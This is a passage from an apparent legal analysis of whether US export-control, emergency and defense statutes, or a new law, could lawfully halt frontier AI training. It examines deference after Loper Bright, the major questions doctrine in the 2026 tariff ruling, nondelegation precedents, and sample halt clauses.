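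The treatment of ordinary software also counts against Commerce. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but excludes object code, the translated version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source from it. Harvard Law Review questions why model access should count as a release because distillation is possible, when sharing object code doesn't count as one even though reverse engineering is possible. Distillation is arguably even further from a release, since the copying lab gets a model that behaves like the original but has different weights.

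Commerce would have a better case against a foreign lab that it caught distilling a model, because that lab's access would no longer be theoretical. Even then, under the 2016 rule, the person who uses a password to take technology out of a database is generally responsible, and the company that stored it there is not, unless it knew or conspired. By analogy, a developer that knowingly kept serving a distiller would be more likely to be held responsible than one that sold access to the public. This theory might support a license requirement for particular accounts or labs, but it doesn't justify one for every foreigner.

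Commerce could also focus on individual answers, which Rozenshtein considers arguable. If a model gave a foreign user the information needed to build a controlled item, that answer might be a written exchange of technology. But the June letter restricted the two models as a whole, and most answers contain nothing that the export rules control.

### How a court would decide the "release" question

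Commerce's own regulation defines "release", so a court would start with the separate rule on deferring to an agency's reading of its own regulations, usually called Auer deference. *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) kept this deference but limited it. The regulation must still be genuinely ambiguous after the court has used every ordinary tool of interpretation. The agency's reading must be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise, and reflect fair and considered judgment. A court can refuse to defer to a new reading that unfairly surprises the people it binds.

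The June letter would probably fail this test. The requirement that an inspection "reveals" technology is hard to read as covering every query. Even if a judge found the word ambiguous, Commerce would be asking for deference to a letter that it sent without warning and that contradicts what it told the public in 2016.

*Kisor* remains the governing rule, but the Supreme Court is considering a related case, *Beaird v. United States*, about how far courts must defer to the Sentencing Commission's commentary on its own guidelines. The Defender Services Office's *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) reports that appeals courts are divided over how *Kisor* affects that deference. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Beaird v. United States U.S. Supreme Court* urges the Court to overrule *Kisor*. At the argument on October 13, 2026, the justices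 seemed skeptical of ending deference to the commentary, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*. Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* reported that Justice Gorsuch worried that keeping it could blow a "pretty big hole" in the Court's rejection of deference, but that his colleagues seemed less troubled. The argument gave little sign that the Court is about to overrule *Kisor*.

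Commerce could avoid the *Kisor* problem by amending the regulation to say that remote use of a model is a release. The dispute would then be about the statute. ECRA defines "export" to include the "release or transfer" of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, but the statute doesn't define "release".

Under *Chevron*, Commerce would have had a good chance of defending the new regulation. A judge could have found that Congress had not addressed remote use of AI models, and then accepted Commerce's definition as a permissible way to deal with distillation. The 2016 position would not have barred the change, because *Chevron* let agencies change their interpretations. A letter to one company would have been harder to defend even then. The Court had largely limited *Chevron* deference to notice-and-comment rules and formal adjudications, so *Loper Bright* matters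 most when an agency uses one of those procedures.

Today the judge would look for the best meaning of "release". In ordinary use, to release technology is to let it out, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. Commerce could still explain the distillation risk, but its explanation would carry less weight under *Skidmore* because of its 2016 position. It could also cite section 4817, which requires it to set "appropriate controls" on exports of emerging technologies. "Appropriate" is one of the Court's examples of a flexible word, so Commerce would have a wide choice of controls, though it would still have to show that there was an export to control.

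Congress has not treated the matter as settled either. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein says the House thought the bill was needed because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign access to software over the internet. A bill passed by only one chamber is weak evidence of what an older statute means, but a developer would certainly cite it.

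A developer might have difficulty getting a court to decide what ECRA means, because the act exempts Commerce's work under it from the APA's provisions on judicial review. The developer would need another legal basis to sue. A judge who reached the question would probably still interpret the statute independently, since *Loper Bright* describes that as the traditional role of judges, which the APA merely codified.

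### Stretching "deployment" to cover a training run

A new statute could lead to the same kind of dispute over a halt. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Rozenshtein, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the government power to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model that presents unacceptable risks. Congress could write a law in roughly those words, letting an agency suspend the deployment of any dangerous "AI system". If the agency used that law to stop a training run, it might argue that a half-trained model is already a system and that the developer deploys the model whenever it runs it inside the company.

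Under Chevron, that argument might have worked if the statute defined neither word. Now the agency would have to show that its reading is the best one, and "deployment" usually means putting something into use after building it. The agency's position could be even weaker if another section required developers to report large training runs, because a judge would probably conclude that Congress knew how to mention training and chose not to do so here. A dissenting appeals judge in the herring case reasoned the same way, concluding that herring boats did not have to pay for observers because Congress had required other boats to pay and had not mentioned them.

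The argument would be stronger for later stages of training than for pre-training, when nobody uses the model. In those later stages, the developer may have a nearly finished model write company software or produce data for training its successor. A court might well call this use internal deployment, even though no customer is involved. An order against that use could slow work on the next model, but it would not cover a new pre-training run that didn't depend on that use.

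If Congress let the agency define "deployment" by regulation, the agency could more safely include internal use. It would still struggle to include pre-training, because the power to define a word does not usually extend to meanings the word can't have. A statute that named training would avoid this dispute.

The agency might instead say that it was only applying the word to the facts, which sounds more like the work that courts leave to agencies. *Loper Bright* acknowledged that courts in the 1940s sometimes, but inconsistently, deferred to such decisions, including a labor board's finding that newsboys were "employees". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy* describes a Supreme Court petition on whether courts may defer when an agency applies a statute to undisputed facts. In June 2026 the Court vacated the ruling below because the government had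 confessed error, so it did not have to answer the question. The agency could therefore still ask for deference, but its position would be weak in a dispute over a training run, because both sides would agree about what the developer's computers were doing and the court would only have to decide whether "deployment" describes it.

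## Does a halt need clear authorization under the major questions doctrine?

Under *Loper Bright*, a court adopts the best reading of a statute, but the major questions doctrine can require more of the government. If the executive branch claims a power of vast economic and political significance, it must show "clear congressional authorization", and a broad or vague phrase usually isn't enough. A general halt under existing statutes would probably need that authorization and lack it. The government might avoid the doctrine by persuading a court that the halt is a matter of foreign affairs, but it would still have to show that the ordinary meaning of the statute authorizes the halt.

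The doctrine changes the result only when the government has a plausible argument from the text. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling against the IEEPA tariffs, Justice Kavanaugh noted that a court does not need the doctrine if an ordinary reading already rules out the power. A halt under IEEPA or section 606(c) of the Communications Act would probably fail on an ordinary reading. The doctrine matters more for the DPA, whose power to "allocate" gives the government its strongest textual argument.

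### The signals courts look for

The doctrine took its present form in four cases between 2021 and 2023. In each, the Court ruled against the agency even though the words of the statute could have covered the agency's action.

| Case | Words in the statute | What the agency tried to do | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | Regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned many evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic | Nearly $50 billion |
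| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told large employers to require vaccination or weekly tests | 84 million workers |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | The EPA set limits meant to shift power generation away from coal | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules | The Education Department planned to cancel student debt | About $430 billion |

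The scale of the power an agency claims triggers the doctrine, and the Court doesn't need an exact figure for the economic impact. In the eviction case, it used the nearly $50 billion that Congress had provided in rental aid as a rough measure of the eviction ban's impact. In *Nebraska*, the sum was much larger, and the country had been arguing about student debt relief for years.

Courts are also suspicious when an agency finds a large new power in an old statute. OSHA had existed for half a century without issuing a broad public health rule like its vaccine mandate, and the Court took this as a sign that the agency had no power to issue one. Courts are also wary when the power doesn't fit the agency's usual work. The CDC's expertise is in disease, but its order regulated landlords and tenants across the country.

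The Court also considers whether Congress has debated granting the power and declined. In *West Virginia* it pointed out that Congress had repeatedly rejected programs similar to the EPA's plan.

An agency can still win a major case. The Court decided *Biden v. Missouri* on the same day it blocked OSHA's mandate, and let the Department of Health and Human Services require vaccination for millions of health workers. The department had never required vaccines before, but it regularly set safety conditions for health facilities.

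### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

In early 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under IEEPA. Most goods from Canada and Mexico faced a 25% duty, and a separate set of tariffs put at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. Small businesses and twelve states sued. On February 20, 2026, the Court held, 6–3, that the President's power to "regulate ... importation" does not include a power to impose tariffs.

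Chief Justice Roberts wrote the main opinion. Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined the parts that interpret the statute, which makes those parts binding. The six justices reasoned that people don't normally use "regulate" to mean "tax", and that the government could not name one federal statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. IEEPA lists "regulate" among nine verbs, including "block" and "prohibit", and none of the others lets the President raise revenue. The government's reading would also have made IEEPA partly unconstitutional, because "regulate" also applies to exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing.

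Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part in which Roberts applied the major questions doctrine. Roberts wrote that it applied with particular force because taxing is a core power of Congress. Congress had previously delegated tariff powers explicitly and with strict limits, such as a maximum rate or a time limit. No President had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century. The sums were also far larger than in earlier major questions cases. The government cited projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion, and said trade agreements reached in reliance on them could be worth $15 trillion.

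Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary statutory interpretation led to the same answer. She combined the nine verbs in the IEEPA provision with the eleven kinds of transaction it covers and got 99 possible actions. The 98 not in dispute let the President restrict or control foreign commerce, and none of them raises money. Jackson also relied on committee reports, which described a power to freeze and control foreign property.

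Kavanaugh dissented with Thomas and Alito. All three support the doctrine, but they thought Congress had clearly authorized the tariffs, partly because a court had upheld President Nixon's 10% import surcharge under the same words in an older statute two years before Congress reused those words in IEEPA. They also argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs.

Kavanaugh's argument for that exclusion starts from the doctrine's two purposes. One is to protect the limits on how much power Congress may delegate, and courts have long applied those limits more loosely in foreign affairs. The other is to follow what Congress probably meant, and Congress often means to give Presidents wide discretion in dealing with other countries. He added that the Court had never before applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), for example, the Court allowed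 the military to detain an American citizen under a general authorization to use force that did not mention detention.

Roberts replied that the power to impose tariffs in peacetime belongs to Congress alone, whatever their effects abroad. Gorsuch doubted that the exclusion would have clear limits, since climate change and COVID-19 were international problems too. Advanced AI is also an international problem.

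### Counting the votes for a national security halt

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) notes that the passages on the doctrine are not binding, because no majority joined them, but may indicate how the Justices will approach later cases. According to a footnote by Kavanaugh, three Justices reject the doctrine and the three dissenters would not use it in foreign affairs, so at most three would use it there. If the Court regarded a halt as domestic, however, the dissenters would rejoin the doctrine's supporters.

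| Justices in *Learning Resources* | If the halt is a foreign affairs matter | If the halt is a domestic matter |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Might apply the doctrine | Would apply it |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Would not apply it | Would apply it |
| Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson | Would not apply it | Would not apply it |
| Votes to apply the doctrine | At most 3 | 6 |

Even the three justices in the first row qualified their positions. Roberts limited his point to tariffs and did not decide how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign relations. Gorsuch accepted that the doctrine may have less force where the President has constitutional authority of his own, such as command of the armed forces.

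Even if six Justices declined to apply the major questions doctrine, they would not necessarily all uphold the halt. Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson voted against the tariffs without relying on the doctrine. If the government kept the votes of all three Justices who dissented in the tariff case, it would still need two more to accept its reading of the statute.

It might not keep all three, because Thomas wrote separately that Congress can hand the President much of its power over foreign trade but cannot delegate the making of rules under which people lose life, liberty or property. He gave rules for trade among the states as an example of what Congress must decide itself. A ban on training inside the United States, backed by penalties, looks much more like such a rule than like a tariff.

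The government could argue that a halt concerns foreign affairs because, for example, a hostile military might steal or misuse the finished model, or because the halt was part of a negotiation with China. Kavanaugh's reasoning covers national security as well as diplomacy, and he accepted that such measures often have large domestic effects. But he stressed that IEEPA expressly concerns foreign affairs and that the tariffs didn't apply to goods produced in America. An American company training a model in Texas is more like a domestic manufacturer than an importer.

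IEEPA and ECRA offer the government its best chance of avoiding the major questions doctrine because they deal with foreign transactions, but their text fits domestic training badly. The DPA's text fits better, but the statute mainly concerns American industry, so a court might well treat a DPA halt as domestic even if the President invoked national defense. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Court refused to let President Truman take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War. That case concerned the President's power to act without a statute, but it suggests that a wartime need does not make control of domestic industry a foreign affairs matter.

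### How an executive halt measures up

A general halt would involve enough money to count as major. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years in the Stargate data center project. Spread evenly, that is more than $60 billion every six months for one project alone, which is above the figure the Court used for the eviction ban.

A six-month halt would cost less than the investment it disrupted, because developers could use the same chips for inference or for training below the threshold. But it would delay new products and might scare off investors who had put money in expecting better models. The total cost would probably fall far short of the trillions in the tariff case, but a plan that cost billions was enough in *West Virginia*. A court would also easily find political significance in an order to stop developing a technology that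 members of Congress are already proposing to restrict.

The age of the statutes also counts against the government, since the DPA dates from 1950 and IEEPA from 1977, and no administration has used either to stop AI training. The government could reply that nobody could have stopped training runs of this size before they existed. Kavanaugh made a similar point when he said Congress did not design IEEPA as a "use-it-or-lose-it" source of authority. That is a fair answer to the lack of past halts, but it doesn't show that Congress ever granted the power to order one.

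ECRA is newer, and Commerce could cite its June 2026 order to Anthropic as a precedent. The order would be weak support because it didn't limit training and no court ruled on its legality. The majority in *Learning Resources* gave little weight to the Nixon surcharge, even though it had survived a court challenge.

A halt ordered by Commerce would fit the agency's expertise better than the order in the eviction case did. Commerce already tests AI models and controls exports of sensitive technology. Ordering a halt because a model might reach a foreign military would be close to that work, but ordering one because a model might escape human control or put millions of people out of work would be much further from it. Even a close fit may not be enough, since Gorsuch agreed that tariffs fall within the President's usual area and still voted against them.

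Past and pending bills would help a challenger only a little. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023) discusses two Senate proposals for a new digital regulator, one from Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren and one from Michael Bennet and Peter Welch. Both died when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. They covered issues like competition and privacy, so their failure is little evidence of how Congress views a training halt.

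The Sanders–Casar bill is more relevant because it would pause the most advanced AI development. A developer could argue that nobody would propose such a bill if the President could already order a pause. But a sponsor may want to make an existing power clearer or permanent, and a bill that has not come to a vote is weak evidence of Congress's views. The developer would have much stronger evidence if Congress voted down a training pause, or removed one from a bill before passing the rest.

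The scale of the order and the age of the statutes strongly suggest that the doctrine applies. The bills add a little support, and expertise could favor either side, depending on the danger officials cite. Together, these factors would probably be enough to defeat a halt under the DPA, because its text already provides only weak support for one.

### The government's replies

The government could argue that emergency statutes are exempt from the doctrine because Congress writes them broadly for events it can't foresee. It lost with that argument in the student debt case, then made it again for the tariffs. Roberts observed that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including one declared during the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. If Presidents can declare emergencies so easily and keep them in force so long, an exemption would leave little of the doctrine.

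An emergency might still help persuade the Justices who reject the doctrine. Sotomayor and Kagan dissented in all four of the earlier cases, and they read broad words broadly when the threat was a pandemic or climate change. They might do the same for "allocate" in the DPA if the danger from a training run were well documented. The government would then need three more votes, and if the Court saw the halt as domestic, at least two would have to come from Justices who apply the doctrine.

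The government could also reply that the doctrine restrains agencies but not the President, who answers to voters. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023) but later vacated the decision. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett have now applied the doctrine to a President. Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should exclude foreign affairs, but not that it should exclude the President. The government would therefore gain little by having the President, rather than the Commerce Secretary, sign the halt.

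The government has a stronger argument in IEEPA's text, which lists the power to "prohibit". A halt is a prohibition, whereas the tariffs failed because taxing differs in kind from the listed powers. Even Kagan's reasoning is compatible with this argument, since she accepted that the President may restrict imports through measures such as quotas and quarantines. But IEEPA also requires a foreign interest in what is prohibited, and a domestic training run may lack one.

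The DPA has the opposite problem. It covers facilities inside the United States, but the power it grants is to "allocate". A developer could cite *Ex parte Burnett*, an 1857 Alabama case that Gorsuch described. A town with express power to license liquor sellers set the license fee at $1,000. The court treated the fee as effectively a ban, and held that the town needed an express grant of power to prohibit sales. A developer could argue the same about an "allocation" that leaves its chips idle, or about an export license that Commerce never intends to grant.

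Finally, the government could argue that a letter to one company doesn't raise a major question. That argument would help if the government's legal theory were equally narrow. For example, if Commerce stopped a single run because it had evidence that the developer was about to hand the model to a foreign military, a ruling for Commerce would give it no power over ordinary training runs.

A court could, however, treat even the first letter as major if Commerce based it on a general power to stop dangerous training that would let it halt any developer at any time. In *Learning Resources*, Roberts considered the power the President claimed, which had no limit on amount or duration, as well as the tariffs actually in force. Because only a few companies train the largest models, a handful of letters could also have almost the same effect as an industry-wide rule.

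### How far a new statute escapes the doctrine

A delegated halt would satisfy the doctrine if Congress expressly granted the power. If a statute said that an agency may "order a developer to suspend the training of a model", the agency would have clear authorization, however much money was at stake. Congress doesn't need to use particular wording. Gorsuch wrote that "tax on imported goods" would have served as well as "tariff", so "stop developing a model" would probably serve as well as "suspend training". A statutory halt avoids the issue because Congress makes the decision itself.

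In the Brookings commentary, two former officials of the Federal Communications Commission were more pessimistic. They warned that the doctrine could threaten even a new AI regulator created by Congress, because nobody knew what would count as a major question. They also doubted that Congress could pass a precise enough law. In their experience with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, ambiguous wording had been essential to winning votes.

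It is still hard to say exactly what makes a question major, but that matters much less when a statute names the disputed power. Their warning is more convincing for a law that Congress leaves vague. Suppose a statute lets a new agency "take appropriate measures to reduce serious risks from advanced AI systems" but doesn't mention training. If the agency ordered a six-month halt, the cost would be as large as before, and a developer would argue that Congress meant only measures such as testing and reporting.

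The agency would be in a better position than Commerce is today because its statute would be new and its expertise would match the problem. *Biden v. Missouri* would also help, because Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority that let a health agency rely on general safety language to impose a major new vaccination requirement. With the three Justices who reject the doctrine, those two would make five. But vaccination was already a common condition of work in health care, while stopping an industry's main research activity has no similar history.

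The result could depend on how clear the authorization has to be, and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett disagree about that. Gorsuch treats the doctrine as a rule that protects Congress's lawmaking power, so the executive branch loses unless Congress has plainly authorized its action. Barrett treats it as part of reading words in context, and would accept less direct evidence of authorization.

Barrett explained her view in *Nebraska* with an example in which a parent gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter should not take that as permission for an overnight trip to an amusement park, but it would be different if the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter. A vague AI statute could contain similar clues. If it required developers to notify the agency 60 days before a large training run and required the agency to assess the risk in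 that time, Barrett might infer a power to stop the run. Gorsuch would be more likely to ask why Congress had not granted that power explicitly.

The drafting history could weaken the agency's case if Congress removed a power to suspend training from an early version of the bill. Challengers lack that kind of evidence today. The agency's own statements would matter too. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco, although nicotine fit the statute's definition of a drug, partly because the agency had said for decades that it lacked that power. An AI agency that spent years assuring developers it could only require tests would have similar trouble if it later ordered them to stop training.

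## Can Congress leave the decision to halt to an agency or the President?

If Congress expressly authorized an agency to suspend training, a developer could no longer win by arguing that the agency lacked clear authorization. It could instead invoke the nondelegation doctrine and argue that the Constitution requires Congress to make that decision itself. Today this argument would probably fail against any statute that specified what danger the agency should look for, but several justices favor a stricter doctrine that would invalidate some halt statutes.

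### The intelligible-principle test

Article I of the Constitution gives "all legislative Powers" to Congress, and the Supreme Court has long held that Congress cannot pass them on. But Congress cannot foresee every case, so it may let officials use judgment in carrying out a law. In *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Court upheld a statute that required the President to adjust tariffs to equalize American and foreign production costs. It held that Congress may leave such work to others if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow.

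Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Congress must make clear the general policy the agency has to pursue and the boundaries of its power, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has obeyed. Congress must give more guidance to an agency whose decisions affect the entire national economy than to one that defines the term "country grain elevator". A power to halt the largest training runs would need to come with a good deal of guidance.

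The Court has struck down legislation on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the law let the President ban interstate shipments of "hot oil", meaning oil produced beyond state quotas. It identified the oil clearly but gave no criterion for whether or when to ban it. A halt statute would have the same flaw if it defined the covered training runs precisely but said only that the President "may prohibit" them, and a developer challenging it would have a strong precedent.

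*A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* concerned a much wider power. The President could approve "codes of fair competition" for trades throughout the country, guided by little more than the aim of reviving the economy. Justice Cardozo called this "delegation running riot". The code for New York's poultry trade often made it a federal crime for a butcher to let customers pick their own chickens.

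Later statutes with broad wording have survived. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court upheld a provision that tells the EPA to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". The provision names no level of pollution, but the Court read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor looser than necessary, and held that this was enough guidance even for standards that affect industry nationwide.

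### The stricter test in *Gundy*

In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court considered a 2006 law that requires sex offenders to register. Congress wrote detailed rules for people convicted after the law passed. For the roughly 500,000 people convicted earlier, it gave the Attorney General authority to "specify the applicability" of those rules. Herman Gundy, one of the earlier offenders, faced up to ten more years in prison for failing to register.

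The Court upheld the law 5–3, with Justice Kavanaugh not taking part. Justice Kagan, writing for four justices, read the law as an instruction to register the earlier offenders as soon as feasible, which left the Attorney General only questions of timing and administration. She wrote that if this delegation was unconstitutional, most of government was too. Justice Alito provided the fifth vote but said he would support reconsidering the Court's approach if a majority were willing.

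Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas. In his view, Congress must make the policy decisions itself whenever it regulates private conduct. It may let officials fill in details, as when it had a tax official design the stamps for margarine packages. It may also make a rule depend on a fact that an official has to find. And it may give the President wide discretion over matters where the Constitution already gives the President some power, such as foreign affairs.

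Gorsuch accepted that a detail or a finding of fact can have large consequences. To decide whether a statute leaves officials only to find facts, he would check whether Congress listed the facts they must consider and the criteria for judging them. He also said Congress could have written the registration law to require every earlier offender to register, then let the Attorney General exempt those who posed no "imminent hazard to the public safety" comparable to that from newly released offenders. Congress could regulate AI training in the same way, with a general ban and exceptions that depend on findings of fact.

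### What the Court required in *Consumers' Research*

In *Consumers' Research*, the Court declined to tighten the test. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes communications services for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no rate or cap, but told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect an amount "sufficient" to support the program. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that Congress had given the FCC an unlimited power to tax.

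The Court rejected the challenge, 6–3. Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh, Barrett and Jackson. She reasoned that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, since a friend asked to order sufficient food for five people should not order 500 pizzas. The statute also specified who should benefit and limited the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and already in wide use.

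The challengers wanted a rule that any law raising revenue must contain a number, such as a tax rate or a cap. Kagan answered that a cap of $5 trillion would meet that rule while leaving the FCC free to do almost anything. The same reasoning applies to a compute threshold. A threshold of 10²⁷ operations limits which runs an agency can stop, but not when it should stop them. A well-explained standard might be enough without a number.

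The FCC also relied on a private company to estimate the program's costs. The Court allowed this because the FCC made the final decision. It contrasted the arrangement with *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), in which it had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. An agency deciding on a halt could therefore take advice from a private testing laboratory, but a law that let a group of AI companies decide when their rivals must stop would risk being struck down. Justice Jackson, who joined the majority, doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation.

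Kavanaugh wrote separately to defend the intelligible-principle test, which he said was "not toothless". In his view, the major questions doctrine and the end of *Chevron* deference had already reduced the danger of broad delegations. He was more worried about delegations to independent agencies, whose heads the President cannot remove at will, and suggested that a stricter nondelegation rule might apply there. Congress could avoid that objection by giving the halt power to a Cabinet secretary.

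Gorsuch dissented with Thomas and Alito. He pointed out that the companies' payments had risen from less than 4% of the relevant revenue in 1998 to nearly 37%, with no change in the statute. He thought the law failed even the existing test. A developer would certainly quote his statement that Congress must give "far more detailed instructions" when it wants an agency to regulate an entire industry.

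The stricter test lacks a majority. Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito have shown support for it, and Roberts joined the *Gundy* dissent before siding with the FCC. That vote doesn't show that he changed his mind, because the challengers had not asked the Court to replace the current test. Even with Roberts, the stricter test would need a fifth vote from Barrett, Kavanaugh or one of the other three justices, and Kavanaugh has now defended the current test at length. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax" and describes the ruling as another disappointment for people who hoped to revive it. A Cato Institute article replies, in effect, that none of the Court's precedents prevents it from striking down a statute in the future.

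The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources*, the February 2026 tariff case, on the meaning of IEEPA, so it did not change the test for delegation. But Justices Thomas and Gorsuch argued about delegation in foreign affairs in their separate opinions.

### The emergency drug bans in *Touby*

The closest precedent for an emergency halt is the Supreme Court's *Touby v. United States* (1991). The Controlled Substances Act sorts restricted drugs into five lists, called schedules. To add a drug permanently, the Attorney General must ask the health secretary for a scientific and medical evaluation, consider eight factors, and give interested people notice and a chance to comment. The health secretary can veto the listing. The process typically took 6 to 12 months, and drug makers used the delay to sell "designer drugs", drugs with slightly different chemistry from banned ones but similar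 effects.

In 1984 Congress added a faster procedure that let the Attorney General ban a drug temporarily after finding the ban "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The statute required the Attorney General to consider the drug's history and current pattern of abuse, the scope and significance of that abuse, and the risk to public health. To put the drug on the strictest schedule, the Attorney General also had to find that it had a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safe use under medical supervision.

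A temporary ban required 30 days' public notice and lasted one year, or up to 18 months if the Attorney General had begun the process for a permanent ban. The health secretary could comment but had no veto. Anyone who made the drug while the ban was in force committed a federal crime.

Daniel and Lyrissa Touby were convicted of making Euphoria, a drug that the Drug Enforcement Administration had temporarily banned. They conceded that "imminent hazard to the public safety" was an intelligible principle, but argued that Congress must give more specific guidance when a violation can send someone to prison.

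The Court ruled against them unanimously. It did not decide whether criminal penalties require more guidance from Congress, because the required factors and findings would satisfy a higher standard anyway. It also allowed the Attorney General both to ban a drug and to prosecute the people who make it, because the doctrine concerns the division of power between the branches, and Congress may choose which executive official receives the power.

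The statute barred direct court review of a temporary ban. The Court accepted this because people could challenge a permanent ban later, and a defendant could challenge the temporary ban at trial. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Blackmun, considered being able to raise that defense essential. If Congress put the same bar on review in a law on AI training halts, a developer might have to defy a six-month halt and risk prosecution to get a ruling before the halt ended.

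Congress could adapt most of this procedure to AI. It could let a Secretary suspend a training run when necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. It could require the Secretary to consider how the developer's earlier models performed in safety tests, what the new run is likely to produce, and how well the developer protects its model weights. The suspension could expire after a fixed period unless the Secretary completed a slower process.

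A developer could still distinguish *Touby*. A ban on Euphoria affected the makers and users of one drug, while a general halt would affect an entire industry, so a court would expect more guidance from Congress. The drug law also focuses on abuse that has already occurred. A halt would depend on a forecast about a model that does not yet exist, although the Secretary might have evidence from earlier models.

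The most serious difference is that AI models have many lawful and valuable uses, whereas the Attorney General had to find that Euphoria had no accepted medical use before putting it on the strictest schedule. A Secretary would therefore have to decide how much of the models' value to give up for a given reduction in risk. Congress can leave much of that balancing to the Secretary under the current test, but under Gorsuch's test a court might treat it as the policy decision that Congress had to make.

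Gorsuch discussed *Touby* with cautious approval in *Gundy*. He read the decision as treating the Attorney General's task as essentially fact-finding, but he did not say whether that accurately described the drug law.

### Three ways to write the power

The wording of a halt statute would matter little under the current test unless Congress gave almost no guidance, but it could determine the outcome under the stricter test. The table gives the likely result for three sample clauses.

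| Clause | Current test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| **Public interest:** "The Secretary may halt AI training when this is in the public interest." | Probably valid if the rest of the statute gives the phrase a meaning | Very likely invalid |
| **Stated danger:** "The Secretary shall halt a training run on finding that it is likely to produce a model that can help an untrained person make a biological weapon." | Valid | Probably valid |
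| **Certification:** "No one may train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations until the Secretary certifies that the developer has passed the security and shutdown tests in this Act." | Valid | Very likely valid |

Precedents support the public-interest clause. In 1943 the Court upheld the FCC's power to license broadcasters in the "public interest", and it has since held that such words take their meaning from the purposes of the statute. If the rest of the halt statute dealt with weapons and loss of control over AI systems, a court could read the clause as covering only those dangers, and the Secretary could not then halt training to protect jobs. But if the statute contained little besides the clause, the Secretary's power would look much like the power over oil in *Panama Refining*.

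Gorsuch would give those precedents little weight. In his *Consumers' Research* dissent, he explained that "public interest" may have a concrete meaning in broadcasting, where the government divides up a limited supply of publicly owned airwaves. The Court found in 1974 that the same phrase didn't give the FCC enough guidance for raising revenue. AI training has no regulatory tradition that could supply the missing meaning, and the clause leaves the Secretary to decide which harms matter and how much.

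Congress decides more of the policy in the stated-danger clause, because it has chosen the harm and the Secretary must act once the required finding is made. A developer might object that "likely to produce" calls for a prediction, not a finding of fact. But in the 19th century, Congress made construction of the Brooklyn Bridge depend on a finding by the Secretary of War that the bridge would not interfere with ships on the East River. That finding was a prediction, since the bridge had not been built, and Gorsuch cites the case as an example of permissible fact-finding.

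Small changes could weaken the clause. If Congress replaced "shall" with "may", the Secretary could ignore a danger after finding it, or stop one developer and spare another. If Congress replaced the reference to a biological weapon with "a grave risk to society", the Secretary would have to decide what counts as grave. Both changes would probably pass the current test, but a court applying the stricter test could object to either one.

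The certification clause is the safest because Congress itself imposes the ban. The Secretary only determines whether a developer has met the conditions for an exception, and if the Secretary does nothing, the ban stays in force. Voters would also know whom to blame for the halt, and preserving that accountability is one of Gorsuch's main reasons for limiting delegation.

Congress has long passed laws that take effect when an official finds a fact. During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain and France each tried to stop the United States from trading with the other. Congress provided that if the President found that one had stopped interfering with American trade, an embargo would apply to the other. In *Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States* (1813), the Court saw no reason why Congress could not exercise its discretion "conditionally" as well as directly. The Brooklyn Bridge law is even closer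 to the certification clause, because it made a domestic project wait for an official's finding.

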